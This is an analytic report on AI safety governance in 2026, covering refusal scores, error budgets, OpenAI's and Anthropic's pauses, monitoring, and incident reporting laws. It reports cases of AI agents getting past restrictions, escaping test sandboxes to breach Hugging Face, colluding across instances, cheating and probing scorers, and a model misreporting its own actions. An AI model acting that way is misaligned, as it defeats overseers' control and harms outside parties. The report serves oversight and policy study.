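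The same test is stricter about software updates than Waymo's combined mileage is. If a company replaces a tested model with an unassessed one, the old results may stop counting. However, somebody has to record in advance which conditions each piece of evidence depends on, and Shajari acknowledges that detecting unforeseen changes is an unsolved problem.

Permissions can also change between approval and action. Shajari gives the agent's permissions a version number, which goes up whenever they change. If an order is approved under version 41 and the agent's trading limit falls while the order is waiting, the version becomes 42 and the system rejects the order. Shajari tested the rule for both loss and recovery of permissions, in one prototype with a simulated broker, and does not claim that the results extend to other uses.

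### Why one score can hide a severe failure

Any such rule has to combine several warning signs into one decision. A common method is a weighted score. Each detector gives a reading m between 0 and 1, each reading has a weight w, and the system refuses an action when the total reaches a threshold τ:

refuse if w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ ≥ τ

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) takes an example from an evaluation software company's documentation. In it, three hazard readings are weighted 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and added together, and a message is blocked if the total reaches the threshold of 0.6. If a message is 85 per cent likely to be asking for someone's login details, that reading adds 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38 to the total. With no other warning signs, the message gets through. It would get through even if the detector were certain, because 0.45 is below 0.6. In effect, the clean readings cancel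 out the severe one. In another guide, the company checks each hazard separately.

Zabolotnii compares this kind of score with a stricter rule, under which an agent may act only if it passes every mandatory check. A check that fails or returns no result blocks the action, however good the other results are.

The comparison is a failure-injection study, in which Zabolotnii deliberately built faulty cases to see which rule would stop them. In each of the 174 cases, a coding agent proposes a change to a file. Half of the cases are harmless, and of the 87 faulty ones, 63 had to be blocked and 24 needed a person's review. The last column of the table covers a separate set of cases written by another company's AI model.

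| Rule | Wrongly admitted, of 63 to block | Wrongly admitted, of 24 to review | Wrongly refused, of 87 harmless | Wrongly admitted, of 79 faulty cases in the separate set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the published example weights | 56 | 24 | 0 | 78 |
| Score with settings chosen in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 | 35 |
| Strict rule | 0 | 0 | 2 | 35 |

The strict rule's zeros are less impressive than they look. On the first run, it also admitted 7 of the 24 review cases. Zabolotnii then improved the checks and ran the same cases again.

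The score with settings chosen in hindsight made the same decisions as the strict rule. Zabolotnii explains this with a proof for yes-or-no detectors, provided each is the only one to respond in at least one case. The two rules then agree on every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any single alarm then causes a refusal and nothing can offset it. The 56 wrong admissions out of 63 therefore result from one set of weights, and a score can avoid them by giving up averaging.

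An error budget has the same weakness because it treats every failure alike. Google gives the example of an app that stores people's contacts. One fault occasionally stops profile pictures from loading, while another shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Both could produce the same number of errors, but Google says only the second would justify shutting down the whole service while engineers investigate.

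Weighting errors by severity is of limited help, because the budget can still allow several serious errors. Suppose a regulator gives an AI developer a budget of 1,000 points and deducts one point for each minor error and 100 for each serious one. After nine serious errors, the developer still has 100 points left. For a single serious error to stop releases, it has to use up the whole budget, which amounts to a separate limit of zero serious errors.

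Separate limits for serious and minor errors are the better approach, and Google already sets separate targets for different classes of request, such as those from paying and non-paying customers. But serious errors are rare, like deaths in driverless taxis, so a clean record is weak evidence that a developer is safe. A limit of zero is therefore useful only for flagging a problem when a serious error occurs.

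### Errors that nobody detects

The separate set contained 124 cases, 79 of them faulty. Zabolotnii had an OpenAI model write all 124 from the policy and a public description of the checks, without giving it the checks themselves or the earlier cases. The strict rule and the score with settings chosen in hindsight admitted the same 35 faulty cases.

Some of those admissions were arguably not failures of the checks. Zabolotnii reviewed all 35 and attributed two to the test set-up, eleven to obviously fake passwords that the checks ignore by design, and six to faults that the checks were never meant to catch. That leaves 16 wrong admissions out of 62, or about 26 per cent.

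A different decision rule would not have stopped these 16. When no detector responds to a fault, every reading is zero, so the score is zero and the action passes every check. The strict rule blocks an action when a check gives no answer, but only if someone included that check.

The percentages are weak evidence about real agents because all the cases are artificial. Outsiders also cannot rerun the original test, since the checks are private. An earlier version of the study reported 280 cases, but most turned out to be near-duplicates. The point about undetected errors still holds because it rests on logic rather than on the numbers.

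Google looks for such gaps by comparing its error counts with complaints. In one example, customers filed 40 support tickets on a day when the service used none of its error budget. Complaints show engineers where to look, though they don't correct the count. Thurgood's policy requires the team to work on reliability if miscategorized errors would have taken the service over budget.

This would be a more serious problem if a developer's compute depended on its incident rate. A developer with poor detectors would report few errors and receive more compute, and it might lose some if it improved its detectors and reported more errors. A regulator would therefore need to set a minimum standard for detection as well as a limit on errors.

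### From a company's own rule to a regulator's

A regulator could copy several parts of Google's system. It could agree an error budget with a developer before anything goes wrong, and require a trial release alongside the old version. It should also copy the exemption for urgent repairs, since a freeze that stopped a developer from fixing a dangerous fault would do more harm than good.

The measurements are harder to transfer to AI. Google reasonably calls its monitoring system a "neutral third party" in disputes between two groups of its own employees, but a developer's monitoring system isn't neutral between the developer and its regulator. California, for example, accused Cruise of withholding crash footage. Errors are also harder to count. A web server normally returns a standard code when a request fails, but people may have to judge whether an AI model's answer was harmful, and they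 may disagree.

Google can also set its targets according to its own costs. In its example, a service earns $1 million and could raise its success rate from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. The improvement would bring in another $900, so it is worth making only if it costs less than that. This calculation leaves out losses to anyone other than Google. That may not matter much for a mobile game, but a serious AI incident could harm people who never used the product. A regulator would have to account for harm to those people when setting the target, and couldn't let the developer loosen it whenever a launch was at risk. The two sides would also have no shared chief technology officer to settle disputes, as there is when a company restricts its own models.

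A halt on releases may also improve AI safety less than it improves reliability. It works at Google because changes cause most outages, so a service is usually safer if left unchanged. An AI model already in use can keep causing harm during a freeze, especially if people are still finding new ways to misuse it. California's power to cut the number of driverless cars on the road is more useful here because it reduces exposure to software that is already running. The equivalent for AI would be to limit how much a model runs or which tasks it may perform. The developer would need to control every copy to enforce those limits, and once it has published a model for download, it can't impose them or restore an old version on other people's computers.

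## Pauses and restored access at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

A developer that controls every copy of its model can restrict it in several ways without switching it off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up an early list of what a developer can do:

- block particular users or groups;
- limit how often people use the model, for example by capping its outputs per hour;
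- filter its answers or remove features;
- prohibit some uses, such as high-stakes ones;
- shut the model down.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers set thresholds for these responses in advance and decide who has the authority to act. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour, and a political group then uses the model to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back the lower limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, once it has identified the culprits and added other restrictions.

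They were writing about models that customers already use. In 2026, the misbehaviour that led OpenAI to hold models back mostly occurred inside the company, during training, testing and employees' own use, so OpenAI mostly restricted itself. Anthropic, a rival developer, also paused some of its work.

### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, a post of 20 July 2026, describes a model that can work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one test, it was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and posted the results there. OpenAI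 quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and several later record-setting entries credit it, so withdrawing the model could not undo the disclosure.

OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable by itself. It then reran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

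OpenAI did not state a pass mark for this test, and its severity ratings are debatable. In one case rated low, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out, so nothing happened. If an AI developer may grade its errors by their outcomes, its incident rate will depend partly on luck. The FAA, by contrast, counts an engine shutdown even if it turns out to be harmless.

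### The Hugging Face breach and the summer pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped the isolated environments meant to contain them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it ran without many of the safeguards OpenAI applies for customers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents the next day.

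METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI similarly reported that most of the agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had found it. The attack didn't help them because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this.

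OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

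On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the breach, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, gives both the breach and Astra as reasons for slowing down. Many Astra workloads had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued.

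OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

### Error rates that OpenAI measured afterwards

OpenAI's investigation later produced the kind of figures that a rule based on incident rates would need. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind the breach. As the run went on, agents increasingly probed systems outside their permitted limits, and severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more common. These smaller failures preceded a serious one, like the engine shutdowns that the FAA counts. If OpenAI had tracked the rates at the time and set a limit in advance, it might have stopped the run before July.

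But OpenAI found the rising rates with a monitor that it had improved with hindsight to recognise the types of behaviour involved in the breach. An internal team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was, and they allowed the hacking tests to resume. A rule based on error rates would have helped only if someone had already decided to count these events.

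It would also have needed a sensible measure of use. The main hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the breach. An average over all 898 would have hidden how much of the trouble came from the hardest fifth, and a developer could lower it by adding easy tasks.

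Error rates among customers would have been an even worse guide to the danger of internal tests. OpenAI later tested how readily a model compromised computer systems during this kind of evaluation, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A developer could therefore see very few errors among customers while its internal tests were dangerous.

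OpenAI now requires much wider monitoring of its internal work. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it runs and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated checks, which also read its reasoning. The highest-priority alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under the August procedure, people still had to order the pause, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described it as immediate.

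OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as running the models it covers. eWeek overstated this as a fifth of a computing cluster. If the monitored work used 30 per cent of a developer's compute, the monitoring would use another 6 per cent (0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06). Under any rule that grants compute in return for a low error rate, some of that compute would still have to go towards finding the errors first.

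### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to find obscure information without internet access. It got past the network restrictions, reached a public chatbot and sent it 18 requests for help. OpenAI's automatic stop failed, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, staff took five times as long as it allows.

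OpenAI stopped that run. Around 25 September it also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume after confirming that it had closed the network gap and doing further red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that hours earlier OpenAI had disclosed other incidents in which its agents exceeded their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI itself attributed the pause to the network gap, and said it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

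OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026, describes the company's frontier training as taking place without live internet access. This suggests that at least some training had resumed by then.

OpenAI's explanation for the September pause refers to a safety case, like those California requires from driverless-car companies. The safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The second was more or less true, since there was an alert, but detection was of limited use because the run was not stopped promptly.

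In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as a goal for now, and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. But even an imperfect safety case helps in deciding when to stop a run, because it lists the assumptions behind the permission to continue. A single event that disproves one of those assumptions is enough reason to withdraw permission, however low the error rate.

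That same week, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. In tests, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools even where that might be unsafe. The decision was separate from the September pause. OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as the normal course of business. In November, the company still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

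### Anthropic's narrower pauses

Anthropic's models had also reached the systems of real organisations during evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own hacking tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the two models would require the number of test runs for each.

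In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These statements are compatible because a developer can stop the work that seems most dangerous and continue training the model in other ways.

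Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Under such a policy, a developer in a close race could continue while one with a significant lead paused, even if their models were equally dangerous and their safeguards equally poor.

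### What governed the decisions

OpenAI itself decided when to impose and lift each of its restrictions. The table lists the two-week pause and the longer hold on the largest run separately.

| What OpenAI restricted | Trigger | Length | Condition for restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' use of the long-running model | Unwanted actions in internal use | No dates given; limited access was back several weeks before 20 July | Better results when OpenAI reran earlier failures with new safeguards |
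| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The breach, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | One agent reaching the internet on 20 September | From about 25 September; some training had probably resumed by 18 November | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further red-teaming |
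| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than GPT-6 Astra on honesty and on staying within its permissions | Still held back on 18 November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |

Single events led to the pauses in July and September. None of the triggers was an error rate crossing a preset limit, and OpenAI used no formula to decide how much to restrict. The Critical level is a threshold for Astra's capabilities, not its error rate, and OpenAI applied stricter controls while still unsure whether Astra had reached it. The conditions for restoring work were mostly lists of repairs to complete. The FAA's conditions are similar, but an airline has to satisfy the FAA rather than itself.

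The GPT-6.1 decision comes closest to using an error rate, because tests of dishonesty can measure how often a model misleads people. OpenAI compared those results with the previous model's, much as Google compares a trial release with the version already running. A regulator could use the same comparison to require that a new model do no worse than the current one. It would not need to set an absolute limit, but it would accept whatever faults the current model has.

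### Wider access to Astra

OpenAI's release of Astra shows how it decides to expand access. By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, meaning that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) dates the release to 3 September.

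Ordinary customers received a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and accounts that OpenAI considers risky face broader refusals. A small group of testers would use the full cyber abilities first. Access would then widen through Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for people who defend computer systems. This combines three restrictions from the 2023 list, those on users, features and purposes.

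OpenAI supported the release with error rates from tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses forbidden hacking requests designed to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

In the first test, Astra still failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of requests. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, someone who made eight would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why refusals alone would be a weak defence against a persistent attacker. OpenAI's other protections include software that screens requests and monitoring of accounts.

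The zero in the second test is encouraging, particularly because the test imitated the conditions of the July breach and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials. By the same 3/n rule as for driverless cars, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent after 100 clean trials. A model might also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

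OpenAI announced the order in which people would get the full cyber abilities but set no numerical threshold for either step. For instance, it didn't specify how many weeks of use, with how few incidents, would be required for access to Daybreak Blue. It said only that it would keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce needless interruptions and widen access.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a system that would take account of a model's record. They divide models into three tiers, for learning, research and development, and frontier use. A model's capability, autonomy, declared purpose and the stakes of its field of use each indicate a tier, and the highest one applies. A harmless purpose therefore cannot offset a dangerous capability, which avoids the averaging problem that Zabolotnii found in weighted scores. Within a tier, a model with good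 evidence of safety gets the broadest access allowed. That evidence includes its incident history, test results and whether its safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them.

They recommend that an independent body assign the tiers, because no outsider verifies the tiers developers assign themselves. Under this proposal, someone other than OpenAI would have decided Astra's tier.

### The case for and against discretion

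New kinds of failure are the best argument for leaving these decisions to judgement. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and the long-running model is a good example. The company's existing tests had not captured its failures, so a rule tied to those tests would have allowed its use to continue. A low error rate would have been equally misleading in September. If one agent in 100,000 reached the internet, the rate would be 0.001 per cent, well within almost any error budget, but stopping would still be right.

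Relying on judgement also let OpenAI keep safety research going while other work waited, and restart each workload once it was secure. An automatic cut in compute would have been less selective and might have delayed the repairs.

The main argument against pauses is commercial pressure. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in August, and Axios noted that their different approaches to safety could put them on different release timelines. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a company that withdraws a model could lose ground to less careful rivals, damage its reputation and face legal trouble. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI wants common thresholds because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind.

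There is little direct evidence that this pressure distorted any of OpenAI's decisions in 2026. The company delayed its largest run and cancelled a release, both of which were presumably expensive. It attributes the missed warnings before the July breach to poor escalation, and nothing it has published suggests that anyone ignored them to save time. But outsiders must rely largely on OpenAI's own account, and they had no published limit to check its decisions against. Anthropic's revised policy is clearer evidence, since it explicitly makes competition a reason not to pause.

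Judgement can also be slow, as the two and a half hours in September showed. By November, OpenAI had automated part of the process. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a system that stops a training job when monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Moving a model to the next stage still requires a safety review, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board may look at the result. Larsen and Moghaddam proposed a similar rule for AI agents, under which software can reduce permissions but only a person can increase them.

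OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. This doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to give the instruction, which was the slow part in September.

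## Incident reporting laws and the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI chose how much to tell the public. A regulator that tied compute to incident rates couldn't rely on voluntary disclosure. It would need developers to report every incident of a defined kind within a fixed time, along with a measure of how much their systems were used. Three US states and the EU have passed laws that require incident reports, but a regulator couldn't calculate an incident rate from what those laws require.

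### Who must report, and how soon

The deadlines below come from the reporting section of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as hosted by Counsel Stack; New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315); and a summary of the EU's Code of Practice by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

| Law | Who must report | Ordinary deadline | Reporting duty in force in December 2026? |
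|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | 72 hours | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity | Yes, since August 2025 |

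All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois will also require outside audits, starting in 2028 according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

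The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce this requirement since August 2026. The deadlines in the table bind only companies that have signed the Code. Signatories must also explain the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

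A report to one of the states can be much shorter. It must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It doesn't have to include how much the model was being used, so the state could count incidents but not calculate a rate. Outsiders will know even less, because individual reports are exempt from public-records requests. The states will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

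### Whether the breach was a reportable incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" identically. It must fall into at least one of four categories:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
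- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

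In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Institute for Law and AI, 2026), Arnold and Llerena applied this definition to the breach and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. The breach would have to meet all three of that category's conditions.

Arnold and Llerena find it arguable whether the breach met the first condition, deception. The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigations strengthen the case for deception, since many of the agents had cheated and expected the scorer to check for it. It is still debatable whether fooling a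 scorer counts as subverting the developer's "controls or monitoring".

The second condition is probably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability in a sealed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy. The breach was far from causing mass casualties, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk somewhat. One could reply that the legal definition of catastrophic risk mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and the breach involved both. But the laws don't explain what makes an increase "material", so a developer that preferred not to report would have a reasonable argument for not doing so.

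If the breach qualified, California's deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July. OpenAI published a summary on 21 July, before either deadline. The summary left out how hard the test environment was to escape and whether there had been earlier warnings, but a state report wouldn't have had to include those details either.

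The EU's rules may fit better. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. However, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release, and the model mainly responsible for the breach was internal. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, was also involved, so the duty to report might depend on each model's role in the breach.

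Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the state laws is that a developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has risen, until someone has investigated, and reports are supposed to prompt that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of loss of control and model theft even when no harm results, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. Officials could revise the list and demand more detail.

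That would help with a graduated release rule too, because the present definition leaves out nearly all the smaller failures that come before a disaster. For example, most of the unauthorised probing in the training run before the breach would not have been reportable in any of the three states. The FAA counts engine shutdowns, but the states count something closer to crashes, so most developers would report zero incidents in most years, whether they were careful or lucky.

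### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to work out which incidents a reporting system should catch. They drew 27 possible considerations from AI law, incident databases and the rules of other industries, and reduced them to eight criteria that an assessor applies in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is this kind of incident excluded, as military uses often are?
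3. Did it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights or loss of the developer's control?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Is there permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a wider weakness?

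Answering yes to the third question is enough to escalate the incident, even if it has caused no harm. The Hugging Face breach would presumably count as a loss of control.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at which step each would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time. They then varied the facts to see when the answer changed. Under the criteria, five incidents called for escalation, two called for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded.

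One of the five concerned Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Thousands of users, acting separately, used it to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. AI plainly played a part, and no exclusion applied. There was no weapon, theft of weights or loss of control, so the incident did not escalate at the third step. Each image alone would have scored only 2 or 3 for severity. But the fourth criterion groups the images because they share a cause, and Gomez and colleagues judged the group severe enough to escalate.

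That last judgement is open to question because escalation requires level 4, and by the severity scale's written descriptions, the images reached only level 3 in each category of harm. The scale has no way to add up harm across categories. The assessors reasonably escalated the images because they considered the total harm severe, but someone applying the scale literally could have reached a different result. Gomez and colleagues also built the criteria, chose the incidents and did the scoring, so the exercise is better at exposing gaps than at showing that the criteria work.

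They identify four patterns in existing laws that cause incidents to go undetected:

- **Waiting for harm.** A developer may see its model help with a weapon but never learn what the user did next.
- **Assessing each incident alone.** California's law has no provision for adding up related incidents. EU rules for financial firms require them to combine computer failures that share a root cause.
- **Thresholds that nobody can apply.** An AI developer can't easily tell from its data whether it has infringed a fundamental right, as the EU definition asks. California's figure of 50 casualties is clear, but it would miss a breach that distressed 10,000 people.
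- **Looking only for separate events.** Some harms are continuous. By OpenAI's figures, about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

The last example shows why a single incident can be the wrong unit for reporting, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those symptoms. If each affected user triggered a report, the reports would never stop. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a regulator should set a normal level and respond when the rate rises abnormally above it, as banks do with fraud losses. This rate is close to the indicator a graduated release rule needs. Developers would have to agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously, and they currently do neither.

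### Choosing what to divide by

The choice of a measure of use can decide whether an incident rate rises or falls. In this invented example, a developer has five incidents in the first quarter and ten in the second:

| Measure of use | First quarter | Second quarter | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 125 million | Rises from 5 to 8 per 100 million |
| Agent-hours | 50 million | 100 million | Stays at 1 per 10 million |
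| Accelerator-hours (one AI chip running for an hour) | 200 million | 800 million | Falls from 2.5 to 1.25 per 100 million |

The same ten incidents would cost the developer compute under the first measure and might earn it more under the last.

The number of users is a reasonable measure for harmful answers in a chat, but useless for a breach like Hugging Face's, which occurred in a test with no customers. Agent-hours fit that case better because they measure how long agents had a chance to misbehave. But a developer could pad the hours with trivial tasks, and a faster agent can do more damage in an hour.

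Compute is the worst denominator for the incident rate in a rule that also allocates compute. A developer could lower its rate by using more chips on harmless work, then receive more chips as a reward. The developer in the table could also go from five incidents in the first quarter to 20 in the second and stay within a fixed limit of 2.5 incidents per 100 million accelerator-hours, even though people outside the company would suffer four times as many incidents.

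A better rule would count agent-hours separately for customers, internal use and hazardous tests, and would also cap the total number of serious incidents. This would make the rule harder to game, but would leave fewer incidents in each category and therefore weaker statistics.

### The incentive to hide incidents

If a developer loses compute when it reports incidents, it can keep its compute by preventing them or by not reporting them. Workplace injury reporting has a similar problem. US employers generally have to record work injuries that need more than first aid. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, surveyed health practitioners who treat such injuries. More than a third said employers or workers had pressured them to give too little treatment so that an injury would not have to be recorded.

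American aviation reduces this pressure by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoids a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. Voluntary reports show what kinds of things go wrong, but they can't be used to measure how often. The FAA relies on mandatory counts for its rate of engine failures, and it softens the consequences by starting with a review.

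Developers have more to hide than pilots do, because they hold nearly all the evidence. One remedy is to make concealment cost more than the incident. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer L in lost compute. If it conceals the incident, it has a probability q of being found out, in which case it loses the compute and pays a fine F. Concealment doesn't pay if:

q × (L + F) > L, or F > L × (1 − q) / q

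In an invented example, a developer would lose $50 million if an incident became public. If a concealed incident had a one in five chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter concealment. If auditors raised the chance to four in five, $12.5 million would be enough. California's fines reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025), while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for a repeat violation. A $3 million fine would deter concealment in this example only if the chance of discovery were above 94 per cent. All three states fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller developers must report incidents but face no fine if they don't.

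This calculation leaves out lawsuits and damage to reputation, and companies sometimes disclose more than they must, as OpenAI did in July. But the state fines were written for laws under which reporting has little consequence for the developer, and they are far too small for a rule that takes away compute. The EU can fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is much closer to the right size.

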